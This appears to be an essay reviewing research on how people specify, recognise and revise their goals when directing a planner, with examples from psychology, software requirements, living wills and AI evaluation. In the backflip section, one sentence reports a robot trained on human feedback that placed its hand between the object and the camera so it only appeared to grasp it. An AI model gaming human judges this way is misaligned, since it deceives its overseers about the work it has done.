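- **The warning and a target.** Students who had to add at least three objectives added 3.1, those who had to add six added 3.9, and those who had to add nine added 4.9.

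Students later rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.2 against 7.3. They had not yet seen a list, so a list could not have suggested the added objectives. However, the warning told students that forgotten objectives are just as important, which may have raised the ratings. The evidence also doesn't show that all the objectives were already in memory. Bond and colleagues say that people may either recall an objective or construct it from more general knowledge.

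The master-list studies therefore support the moderate claim that people care about a good deal that they fail to write down, and that they can find some of it without being shown it. The exact share they omit, "nearly half" in the summary of the 2008 paper, depends on what was on the list. The follow-up also gives some support to the opposing view, because a few sentences of warning made people much better at specifying their objectives, though they still recognised many more when they saw the master list.

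### Why recognition is easier, and when it fails

Bond and colleagues asked another group of students why they had missed so many of their objectives for buying a poster. About half of those who gave a usable answer said their thinking had been too narrow, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. One wrote that he "got too focused" on a few things.

People's accounts of their own thinking are not very reliable, so the researchers also went back to the 2008 data and sorted the master-list items into four categories. In the first business-school study, students generated 2.6 objectives on average in their best category, compared with the 1.8 expected if categories made no difference. In their worst category, they generated 0.6, compared with an expected 1.4. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives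 the student had generated in them. The top category would look unusually full even if everyone generated objectives at random. The direction of the gap still fits what the students said about narrow thinking.

It also fits research on memory. People tend to recall related things together. Someone thinking about rent easily thinks of deposits and renovation costs, but needs another cue to think of privacy. In 1966 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone found that people recalled many more words from a list when they saw the names of the words' categories. People had more words in memory than they could recall without those names.

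On one common account, recall requires a person to find a candidate in memory and then judge whether it is the right one, while recognition requires only the judgement. With a draft plan to read, the clinic manager can skip much of the search, as when the shared waiting room made her think of privacy.

Seeing part of a list can also make people recall less of the rest, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. In the 2010 research, some students choosing a business school began with four example objectives, three of which concerned the reputation or ranking of the school or its faculty. These students failed to list an average of 10.8 objectives that they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. A set of drafts could have the same effect. If three plans differ mainly in rent and distance, the manager may think about little else.

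Tulving and Donald Thomson showed in 1973 that people can fail to recognise a word they have in memory. Their participants studied pairs of words such as "ground" and "cold". When later asked for words that go with "hot", many wrote "cold" but did not recognise it as a word they had studied. They then recalled it when they saw "ground". Similarly, the manager might care about stuffy rooms but pass over a line about air changes per hour.

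People can also make the opposite mistake and recognise something that was never there. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott had people listen to lists of words like "bed", "rest" and "awake". Many later said with confidence that they had heard "sleep", which was not on the list. The experiments tested memory for words, not goals, but they show that a person's feeling of having known something all along is weak evidence that they did.

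The most serious limit on recognition is that people must first be shown something to recognise. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a diagram, called a fault tree, that sorted the possible reasons a car won't start into branches. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree without three of the six named branches.

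In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing some students a pruned tree, without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. Students who saw the full tree had assigned 7.8% of failures to "other", and 46.8% to "other" and those three branches combined, so students who saw the pruned tree should have put 46.8% under "other". They put only twice that 7.8% there, and spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

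The students and mechanics were estimating facts, not stating goals, but their answers suggest that the manager would probably not notice if every draft left out the vaccine refrigerator. Recognition therefore helps her with objectives that at least one plan serves or visibly violates.

### "I'll know it when I see it"

Software developers ran into this problem often enough to give it an acronym, IKIWISI, for "I'll know it when I see it". Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, counts it among the developments that undermined the older practice of fixing complete requirements before any design or programming. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, opens with a typical case in which an analyst asks a buyer named Sharon what she wants from a new system for tracking chemicals. Sharon can't describe it, but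 she is sure she will know it when she sees it. Analysts dread that answer because developers then have to guess repeatedly at what the buyer wants.

The usual response is to build a prototype, a rough working version that the customer can react to. Barry Boehm and two colleagues compared prototyping with specification in an experiment published in 1984. *Specify First or Build First?*, by Kwan and Berry, describes the experiment in its survey of the evidence. Seven teams of graduate students built the same program, an interactive tool for estimating software costs. Four teams wrote a requirements document and then a design document before building it. The other three wrote neither and demonstrated a prototype in the fifth week. The course leaders reviewed the documents and prototypes, gave feedback, and rated the finished programs.

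The prototyping teams needed 45% less effort, averaging 325 hours of work per team against 584 for the specifying teams. Their programs were easier to use and to learn. The specifying teams' programs did more and handled errors better, and their designs were more coherent and easier to put together.

The prototyping teams' saving in effort is less impressive than it looks, because they saved time largely by building a smaller program. They wrote 40% less code, at about the same rate per hour. The specifying teams also had slightly more members, and only they had to write the two documents.

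That may itself have been an advantage. When someone suggested a new feature, a specifying team would say it was "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise to add it if there was time. Having built something, the prototyping teams had a better idea of how much work a feature would take. A list of requirements makes every item look equally easy to build. This is a reason to doubt long specifications, and one that the fault-tree and master-list studies don't provide.

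Seven student teams are too few to settle the matter, and the task suited prototyping because most of it was designing a user interface, which people can judge by looking. Kwan and Berry also describe a study of 29 products from 17 internet companies, in which products tended to be better when customers had seen an early version sooner. A panel of industry observers judged the quality, but the companies supplied the dates from memory, and well-run companies may both show early versions sooner and make better products. In a later experiment, Mathiassen and Seewaldt found that teams that mixed specifying with prototyping made products at least as good as teams that used only one method.

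### Living wills

A living will states which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to decide. It takes effect only once they are that ill, so they can't correct it then, whereas a software team can rewrite a bad specification when the customer complains. In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) reviewed the evidence on living wills and concluded that American policymakers should stop promoting them.

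Part of their argument is that people can't predict what they will want. A pooled analysis of eleven studies found that 29% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years. Patients in one study wanted such treatment less after a stay in hospital, but had almost returned to their earlier view three to six months later. People also have trouble noticing that their views have changed, so they are unlikely to update the document.

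Preferences are also hard to write down. The first living wills stated general wishes, which were too vague to guide a doctor. Later forms asked detailed questions about particular treatments, more than patients could understand. Drafters then tried a "values history", in which patients describe their broad beliefs so that others can infer the answers. Fagerlin and Schneider think such statements are too general to settle an actual case. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer was that they didn't want to be a vegetable.

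The wills also did little to inform the people who had to act on them. In a randomised trial, close relatives of elderly patients, mostly spouses and children, predicted the patient's treatment choices correctly about 70% of the time, whether or not they had read the living will. Living wills didn't improve family doctors' predictions either, but they did improve those of emergency doctors, who had never met the patients. A specification seems to add least when whoever drafts the plan already knows the person well. The emergency doctors' result matters for directing an AI planner, which may have as little information about the person as they did.

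Fagerlin and Schneider recommend replacing the living will with a durable power of attorney, in which the patient names a deputy to decide when the time comes. The deputy will know the diagnosis and the available treatments, which a patient writing a living will could not know. This is ex post approval by a deputy, although the deputy may be wrong about the patient's wishes nearly a third of the time.

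The evidence against living wills is partly evidence against approval too, because a doctor at the bedside also has to choose how to describe a treatment. Researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different ways, and 12% chose it when the description was negative, compared with 30% when it was positive. Three-quarters changed their minds at least once.

A later preference is not always better than an earlier one. Eighteen women in a natural childbirth class had fairly stable views about anaesthesia before labour, moved towards avoiding pain once active labour began, and afterwards moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia for their next child. A birth plan written in advance would have matched their views before and after labour, but not during it. Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider a living will for a patient whose crisis is close, whose condition is clear,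 and whose wishes are strong and specific. Most people struggle to specify their wishes in advance because they cannot yet picture the choice.

### The backflip

AI researchers turned to approval because some behaviour is easy to recognise but very hard to describe in code. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, which is a score for how well it is doing. Someone normally has to write the formula for that reward. For a backflip, the formula would have to cover height, rotation, balance and landing, and a small mistake could reward a robot for falling over.

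In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind let people's judgements replace the formula. A simulated one-legged robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict a reward for every moment of a clip, so that the clips people preferred would have higher totals. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the totals for two clips, the network's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

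*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B))

Equal totals give a chance of one half, and the chance rises towards certainty as A's total exceeds the other by more. The training adjusted the network until these estimates fitted people's choices. Meanwhile, the robot practised whatever earned the highest predicted reward, which produced new clips for people to compare. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, it could do a backflip, land upright and do another. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less graceful backflip.

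Researchers later trained language models the same way, including the one behind ChatGPT in 2022, and reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard step in making AI assistants.

The backflip example supports a narrower point than the master-list studies do. The person comparing clips could say from the start that they wanted a backflip. The comparisons filled in details that the word left out, but they didn't uncover a new objective. They also rewarded whatever looked right on screen. In another task, a robot that was learning to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

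## The case for stating goals before seeing any plan

The person judging backflips could choose only between clips that the robot produced. Anyone who approves plans has the same problem, because she can only pick the best of what the drafter sends. Ralph Keeney thinks most people make decisions this way even when nothing forces them to. They look at the options first, and ask what they want only when they need a way to choose. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he argued that people should decide what they want before they look at options.

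### Values first

Keeney summarises the method in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review). He defines values as the principles a person would use to judge any possible option. Together, they cover everything she cares about in the decision, and options matter only as means to those ends. He calls the usual habit alternative-focused thinking and considers it backward.

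Keeney argues that starting from options narrows people's view of what is at stake. People who developed air pollution standards usually focused on parts per million of each pollutant. If they had asked the people affected what they valued, he says, they would also have heard about health, visibility and jobs. A manager who starts from three leases is likely to compare rents and floor areas, because that is how leases differ.

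He also argues that objectives lead people to options they would otherwise miss. If the manager asks for the best available building, the drafter will search for buildings. If she writes instead that patients should keep seeing the same nurses without travelling much further, the drafter might suggest borrowing rooms in a hospital or offering some appointments at home, which a search for leases would not turn up.

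A written list also lets someone directing a planner check drafts against it. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people barely notice what every draft leaves out. But if "keep the vaccines cold" is on the manager's list, she can look for it in each plan and see that it is missing.

### Do stated objectives lead to better options?

In the first of two studies in *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (León, 1999), two groups worked out the objectives for the same decision, with 14 independent assessments per group. According to Selart and Johansen (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, one group was told to define every objective it could and then suggest solutions, while the other was told to suggest solutions first and then work out objectives. They report that the group that began with objectives covered more aspects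 of the problem and suggested more solutions, with greater variety. The groups were small, but the result fits both of Keeney's arguments.

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important decisions in people's own lives. In the first, people came up with less than half of their worthwhile options when the full set was not obvious. The options they missed were as good, on average, as the ones they found. So people seem to overlook options about as often as they overlook objectives. In the other four studies, people who were prompted with objectives created more and better options.

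Keeney was testing his own method there, so Selart and Johansen's experiment is a useful check. They asked 65 human resources employees at a large Swedish organisation to suggest ways of saving 20,000 kronor in the coming year. Half received objectives and gains that a good solution would achieve, and the other half received only the problem. The employees with objectives produced fewer ideas, about 12 each against 16 to 19 for the others, which is the opposite of what Keeney would predict. But the researchers, who rated the ideas without knowing which group they came from, judged the ideas from the group with objectives more innovative, at 4.38 against 3.42 on a five-point scale.

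The more innovative ideas were not obviously better. The group without objectives suggested things like charging more fees and cutting staff benefits. The group with objectives suggested more planning, better leadership and bigger health programmes for staff, several of which sound like they would cost money. Someone who needed to save 20,000 kronor by the end of the year might well prefer the first group's ideas.

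Selart and Johansen supplied the objectives themselves for practical reasons, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when people state their own. But the employees were working to someone else's objectives, as a drafter does after receiving a specification. If the result carries over, a specification would lead the drafter to produce fewer and more ambitious ideas. An AI drafter can easily produce many ideas, so the manager wouldn't lose much from the smaller number. She would still have to check that the ambitious ideas solved her problem.

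### Criteria that bend towards a favourite

Stating goals early could also protect the manager from her enthusiasm. Like the students choosing between job offers, she can start to care less about a favourite's weak points before she has decided. If she starts to favour the central site while reading the drafts, she may conclude that rent was never very important. A list she wrote the week before would at least show her that she had changed her mind.

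The best-known evidence for this danger comes from hiring. In 2005, Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job such as police chief. According to the summary in *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), the applicant's sex did not affect how people rated the applicant's qualities, but it did affect what they said the job required. Evaluators gave more weight to whichever qualities helped the male applicant, such as toughness or communication skills, and did not do the same for women. Those who shifted their criteria this way also thought of themselves as more objective.

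In another of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, people committed to criteria before the hiring task, and the discrimination disappeared. This strongly supports specifying goals first, because it suggests that evaluators could judge applicants fairly as long as they could not redefine merit after meeting them.

But the original samples were small, and when Tierney and colleagues (including Uhlmann) repeated the study of criteria with far more statistical power, they did not find the same pattern. Male evaluators slightly favoured the female applicants, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against women. Tierney and colleagues think the men may have been trying not to look sexist, since people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women.

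In the replication, the applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria, but evaluators who considered themselves highly objective did shape their criteria in favour of women. So in both studies, people who were confident of their objectivity adjusted the standard to suit an applicant, though in opposite directions. That is some reason to distrust an approver who says she doesn't need to write anything down, but it is much weaker evidence than the 2005 paper seemed to offer, because most people's criteria did not change.

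The replication also left out the experiment on commitment, so the finding that commitment removes this bias still rests on the original study. Better evidence for commitment comes from research on a different kind of judgement. In 2019, Charles Ebersole asked parents and people who expected to become parents to evaluate two studies comparing day care with care at home. Researchers assigned children at random in one study and used statistics to match similar children in the other. Before learning the results, some participants said which method they considered more valid.

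Participants who had not committed themselves tended to reject a study's method when its result contradicted their existing beliefs about child care, but those who had committed themselves did not. Ebersole had registered this prediction in advance and tested it on a large sample.

The results give less support to the idea that people bend criteria towards what they want. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier, smaller study had found that such parents favoured whichever method gave the comforting answer, but Ebersole's participants favoured the method that supported their beliefs. The bias that commitment removed therefore came from prior belief, not wishful thinking.

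For the manager, this finding applies most directly to judging whether a plan will work. She may already believe that removal firms can do anything in a weekend, and so accept a salesman's assurance as proof. If she decides before reading the plans to trust only a written commitment from a firm that has moved an X-ray machine before, she will find it harder to lower that standard for a plan that fits her expectations. It is less certain whether committing early also steadies her judgement of how much privacy matters. The evidence that such judgements shift comes mainly from the job-offer experiments, where the shift usually strengthened a preference people already had.

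### When people write their own criteria

The benefit of committing to criteria is limited by how good the criteria are. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, invited researchers to submit methods for making judgements fairer, and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 people. Participants decided which of 64 applicants to admit to an imaginary honour society. Each application included two grade averages, an interview score, the strength of the recommendation letters and a photograph. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified, so each decision had a correct answer. Without any of the submitted methods, people got about two-thirds of the decisions right and were more lenient towards good-looking applicants.

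In several of the methods, the researchers gave participants criteria in advance, and in others they had participants write their own. The researchers repeated the most promising tests with new participants.

| Method | Correct decisions, first round | Correct decisions, second round | Less favouritism than with no method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 66.5% | 67.8% | |
| Supplied rule: meet two of three standards | 79.5% | 80.3% | Both rounds |
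| Supplied rule: be above average overall | 74.6% | 73.7% | Both rounds |
| Supplied rule with a vague exception | 65.3% | 64.5% | Both rounds |
| Own rule, after estimating the averages | 65.7% | 67.4% | Both rounds |
| Own rule, using one qualification | 66.2% | 65.0% | Both rounds |
| Own thresholds, after seeing the range of scores | 67.3% | 66.7% | First round only |
| Own minimum for every qualification | 65.4% | not repeated | No |

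The two best rules came from researchers who knew how the task defined a qualified applicant. One was to admit anyone who met at least two of three standards: a science average above 3.3, excellent letters and an interview score above 80. Writing their own rules did not make people more accurate. One person's rule required one grade average above 3.5 and the other above 3.1, plus good letters and an interview score above 77. Roy and colleagues calculated that someone who followed this rule perfectly would have got 67.2% right, about the same as someone with no rule.

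Even so, an ordinary rule could make people fairer. Those who estimated the averages and then wrote a rule showed a little less favouritism, perhaps because the rule kept their attention on the qualifications. The effect also appeared among people with hiring experience. In a version of the task that also showed each applicant's political party, writing a rule reduced favouritism towards the participant's own party but not towards attractive people.

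The accuracy figures probably understate how well self-written criteria would work for a preference. Roy and colleagues counted all four qualifications equally, so a participant who thought science grades mattered most would score lower for acting on that opinion. The manager's choice has no correct answer set by someone else, so if she cares more about travel than rent, a specification that puts travel first is right for her. But nobody would give her a good rule either, and the contest gives little reason to expect that she would write one without help.

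An approver is also unlikely to think she needs a method for avoiding bias. More than 80% of participants who received no method believed that looks had played no part in their decisions. One method that failed invited people to cover the photographs with a hand, which would have eliminated the favouritism if they had done it. An organisation that wants its approvers to state criteria first should probably require it.

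### Goals to weigh and limits not to cross

In her first specification, the manager said she would spend no more than a certain sum, close for three days at most, and stay near a bus route. As written, all three are limits, so a plan that breaks any of them is ruled out, however good it is in other ways. A goal, such as a shorter journey for patients, is something she wants more or less of and would trade against other things, so it still counts when other goals outweigh it.

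There is a good argument that limits are easier to state in advance than trade-offs. To tell a drafter how to weigh rent against privacy, the manager needs an exchange rate between them, and such rates are among the least stable things psychologists have measured. A limit seems to need no exchange rate. If she has $80,000 for the move and can't borrow more, she can write that down before seeing any plan, and no set of options should change it. The drafter can also check a plan against that number without guessing what she would think.

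This works for limits that come from outside her preferences, such as a bank balance, a legal requirement or the date when the lease ends, because they are facts she knows or can look up. But "three days at most" comes from her preferences. Taken literally, it means that no saving in rent would make up for a fourth day, which is also an exchange rate, and an extreme one. She probably meant only that she dislikes long closures, and picked a number because the form seemed to require one.

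The honour society contest shows how such limits go wrong. One group of participants read about the benefits of committing in advance, set a minimum for each of the four qualifications, and had instructions to accept only applicants who cleared all four. Their decisions were no more accurate and no fairer than those of people with no method. Consider two applicants who were equally well qualified under the contest's scoring, which converted the letters and interview to the same four-point scale as the grades:

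| | Science | Humanities | Letters | Interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| Second applicant | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |

Anyone who set a minimum of 3.2 for science would reject the second applicant despite the excellent letters. The rule requiring two standards out of three would admit both, because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. The contest suggests that people who turn their goals into limits gain nothing from committing to them. It isn't evidence against limits in general, since nothing in the task was a real limit.

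With a planner, a badly chosen limit can do more damage than a badly stated goal. If the manager understates how much she cares about privacy, she may notice when she reads the plans. But if she rules out a fourth day of closure, the drafter will discard every plan that needs one, and she will never learn that an extra day would have halved the rent. Approval doesn't have this disadvantage.

She can reduce it by testing each limit before she sends it. If she would accept a plan that broke the limit slightly but was far better in every other way, she should write the limit as a goal. For each limit she keeps, she could ask the drafter to report the best plan that narrowly fails it, so that she can see what she gives up by keeping the limit. A spending cap will usually remain a limit, but "near a bus route" will probably become a goal if the alternative is a site with its own car park and a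 free shuttle.

### The problem of the incomplete list

The main objection to stating goals first is that people leave out nearly half of the objectives they later recognise, so they would commit themselves to an incomplete list. Keeney (2021) tells managers to identify the complete set of objectives before creating options, but his own research shows that people rarely do.

Part of the reply is that people can improve the list before they see any plan. Bond and colleagues found that category names helped people do this, as did their warning about missing objectives. The manager facing a blank page might never think of privacy, but a heading such as "what patients experience during a visit" could well remind her of it. A heading takes only a minute to write and, unlike a draft plan, doesn't give her an option to become attached to.

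Some objectives will still be missing, so she should also be able to amend the list. Keeney thinks it is useful to go back and forth between values and options, as long as the values come first. But if she can change the list whenever she likes, she can make it fit a plan she already favours. A reasonable compromise is to allow any change but record it, with the date, the reason and the plan that prompted it.

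Researchers who register their predictions before collecting data follow a similar rule. They may analyse the data in ways they had not planned, but they are supposed to say so. When Roy and colleagues reported that one training exercise had unexpectedly reduced favouritism in the final round, they noted that this was not among their registered predictions, so that readers could give it less weight.

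The manager might record that she added privacy as an objective on Tuesday, after reading the plan with the shared waiting room, because patients would have to discuss their symptoms within earshot of strangers. She can then apply the new objective to every plan, including any she has already rejected, because an objective she applies only to the plan she already disliked is probably an excuse. If the central site has thin walls and an open reception desk, privacy counts against it too.

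The written reason doesn't prove why she made the change, since people can give sincere and fluent reasons for choices they never made. The record is more useful for showing a pattern. If she makes four amendments in an afternoon and all of them help the same site, she or a colleague can see that her criteria have started to shift to fit the site she favours. The experiments on commitment compared people who stated criteria first with people who did not, so they don't show how well stating criteria first would protect people who could formally amend their list.

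The manager can also send an amended list of goals back to the drafter. Once privacy is on the list, she can ask for a fourth plan that gives her patients their own waiting room, instead of choosing among the three she has.

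## The case for developing goals and options together

The manager reads a plan, adds privacy to her list and asks for a fourth plan to fit the new list. Supporters of the third view think everyone should direct a planner this way, rather than stating their goals first or simply approving a draft. The manager can't write a good list of goals until she has seen some plans, and the drafter can't write plans worth seeing until it knows some of her goals. So they should start with a rough version of each and improve both in rounds.

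Developing goals and options together over several rounds makes sense only if a person starts with some values but hasn't settled all her preferences. One careful interview would be enough if she had settled them all. If she had no values before she saw the plans, more rounds would only give the drafter more chances to supply them.

### Basic values and what they imply

In "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of assumptions that researchers make about the people they question. At one end, researchers who hold what he called the philosophy of articulated values assume that people already have an answer to almost any question about what they want, so they only need to be asked clearly. At the other end, those who hold the philosophy of basic values assume that people have ready answers only to the most familiar questions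 and work out the rest from a few general values. Fischhoff also described intermediate positions, in which people have worked out some implications of their values but not others.

The philosophy of basic values is a compromise between Plott's view that people have coherent underlying preferences and the view that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them. The manager cared about her patients' dignity and keeping the clinic solvent before anyone drafted a plan, but she doesn't yet know whether dignity requires a private waiting room at an extra $500 a month. She has to derive an answer from those values, and she could do so badly or reach more than one answer.

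In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) add that people look for cues while making these inferences, in a world that "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". A shared waiting room in a draft plan is one such cue. Fischhoff and colleagues think people are more likely to learn what they want if they understand what is shaping their inferences, which is a reason to make the process slow and visible.

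### Building a preference in the open

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed a way to do this. They criticised surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect a lake or clean the air, because they thought people don't hold values for such things in dollars. In a 1979 experiment, people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same multipliers. For example, a death from alcohol was rated at 0.91 times the larger sum and 0.89 times the smaller one. The groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, but their answers implied dollar values that differed by a factor of about 100.

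So instead of asking for a total, Gregory and colleagues would help people build one from parts:

1. **List what matters.** If a pollutant kills fish in Lake Michigan, experts describe the damage, and small groups of affected people say what they mind about it, such as ugly beaches or lost fishing jobs. The analyst combines their answers into a list that all the groups accept as complete.
2. **Score and weigh.** Each item gets a scale from 0 to 100 over a stated range, such as from no dead fish on an acre of beach to the largest likely number. People then say how much the full range of one scale matters compared with the full range of another.
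3. **Add up.** The analyst combines the weighted scores, and converts the total into dollars using an item whose price is known, such as a ton of fish.
4. **Vary the numbers.** The analyst finds out which judgements change the result most, and goes back to the groups to discuss those.

The analyst also checks the answers against each other. Suppose the manager says that cutting the average journey from 30 minutes to 15 matters twice as much as a private waiting room, and that the waiting room matters four times as much as saving a day of closure. The shorter journey should then matter eight times as much as the saved day. If she says it matters only three times as much, the analyst asks her to think again. In the gambling experiments, such inconsistencies were taken as evidence that people lacked settled preferences, but here the analyst uses them to help people form preferences.

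Gregory and colleagues proposed their method without reporting a trial of it. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel tried something similar in two forums where members of the West German public worked out their values for long-term energy policy. The values participants gave in the formal exercise conflicted with those they gave informally, and they were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. This suggests that they saw the inconsistencies as mistakes to fix, although some may have been deferring to the analysts.

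Gregory and others later developed these ideas into structured decision making, which environmental planners use for decisions such as how to divide a river's water between power stations and fish. A group agrees what the decision is, lists its objectives with a measure for each, and develops several alternatives. Experts estimate how each alternative would perform on each measure, and the estimates go into a table with a row for each objective and a column for each alternative. The group discusses the trade-offs. People often return to an earlier step after seeing the table, because they may think of a new alternative that combines the strengths of two others, or notice that an objective is too vague to measure. The method also separates questions of fact from questions of preference, so the manager would not have to guess whether a firm can move an X-ray machine in a weekend.

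### Learning from examples

Paolo Viappiani, Boi Faltings and Pearl Pu used software to test a quicker version of these rounds in 2006. In example-critiquing search, someone looking for a flat states a few preferences and sees the flats that fit them best. She criticises those flats, perhaps for being too far from the university. The software adds this criticism to its model of her preferences and shows her a new set.

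If the software shows only the best matches, it may never prompt her to mention a new preference. If she hasn't thought about noise, she won't see the quiet flat that costs slightly more, so nothing reminds her that she cares about noise. The researchers therefore added suggestions, which are options that lose to others on the preferences she has stated but would not if she turned out to care about one more thing.

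The researchers measured decision accuracy, the share of people who still preferred the option they had chosen after looking through the whole collection. Suggestions raised accuracy by up to 78% compared with example-critiquing alone and led people to state more preferences. In a related study, example-critiquing was almost three times as accurate as an ordinary search form and took slightly more effort.

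These results are the best quantitative support for working in rounds. But the researchers judged accuracy by what each person preferred at the end, so the results can't show whether the examples uncovered that preference or helped to create it. The flats also came from an existing collection small enough to look through, whereas nobody can look through every possible plan for a clinic.

### Criteria drift

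People who grade AI outputs run into the same problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models decide what made an output good. The model's task was to pick out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their good-or-bad ratings of outputs, and used those ratings to choose an automatic test for each criterion.

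The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they also needed to mark outputs to find out what their criteria were. The researchers called the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift" and described two kinds, each of which they saw in five of the nine participants.

People added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output. One participant marked some outputs before choosing any criteria and found rules that were not in the instructions to the model. Another chose criteria first, regretted it, and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

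People also reinterpreted criteria to fit what the model produced. Two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

Only the added criteria clearly support working in rounds. Someone who notices a new type of mistake has learned something about what she wants, and can apply it to any model's work. But if she changes "all" to "most", she may have realised that her rule was too strict, or just got used to the mistakes. A model that didn't make those mistakes would have given her no reason to relax the rule, so her standard partly depends on how good the model is. Similarly, if every plan closed the clinic for five days, the manager might decide that five days had always been acceptable.

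Some reinterpretation is harmless because it clarifies a rule without lowering the standard. For example, one participant had a rule about hashtags, then saw outputs that dropped the hashtag symbol but kept the name, and had to decide whether the rule covered them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs, but the sessions lasted only about an hour, which is too short to tell.

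### Experts before and after seeing a draft

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for an AI system's answers to questions about nutrition or algebra. The participants wrote criteria first from the question alone, and again after reading three answers.

Reading the answers helped people find faults in them. One dietitian saw an answer that recommended diets she considered harmful, and added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. But people's criteria also shifted toward features the answers already had. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether answers were easy to understand until they had read some, and then wrote an average of 4.2. One asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing answers laid out that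 way.

After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote fewer new criteria on some other subjects. They had written an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions before reading, and wrote 0.6 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's focus. These figures are weak evidence of that, because the second count includes only criteria that the dietitians added or changed, and they may still have held the earlier ones. Even so, the researchers recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, which is close to Keeney's advice.

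### Can an AI system supply the objectives?

If seeing options helps people find criteria, an AI system could look at the options for them. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system that scores large collections of texts, such as patient records or student essays. A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one. Attune turns these reasons into criteria and finds the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible, counting a contradicted tie twice. The user can then correct the scores and edit the criteria.

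Eight experts from fields including medicine and law tried the system, and most thought its criteria were complete. A few added their own, including an emergency surgeon who added the patient's age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child.

Some of the experts added a criterion, saw that no text met it, and felt reassured that Attune's list had been complete. That does little harm when ranking a fixed set of essays, because a criterion that none of them meets can't change their order. It would be a serious mistake with plans, which the drafter can still rewrite. If the manager added "keeps the vaccines cold" and no plan met it, she should ask for better plans. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only criteria that the texts exhibit and doesn't guarantee a complete list.

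On simulated patients from a mass-casualty exercise, Attune matched the clinicians' scores 60% of the time with criteria it found on its own, and 86% of the time after the researchers entered triage guidelines. Criteria found in the options are therefore a poor substitute for good criteria that someone has already written down.

The manager could instead ask an AI system to list her objectives from scratch. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that language models have a similar problem to the students who recognised more objectives than they could list. They gave the models a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and a short list of words. The models were better at judging whether a single word fitted the rule than at listing all the words that did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the largest model in the main series scored 0.77 for judging and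 0.48 for listing.

The models' most common error was leaving things out, and other models rarely caught it. When the researchers planted errors in finished lists, the models reviewing them noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a missing entry, a reviewer has to think of it without seeing it on the page.

The experiments used words and computer code, not human objectives, and in the main ones the models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on tasks with a simple rule. Reasoning did not reliably help when models wrote tests for computer programs, where they had to work out the requirements from a description. Without reasoning, models wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because they invented requirements. Deciding what matters in a clinic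 move is more like writing those tests than finding double letters, so an AI-written list could omit the vaccines and rule out a good site for an invented reason.

Szymanski and colleagues also had five AI models write criteria. The models based theirs on what the answers contained and, unlike the people, did not add criteria for what was missing.

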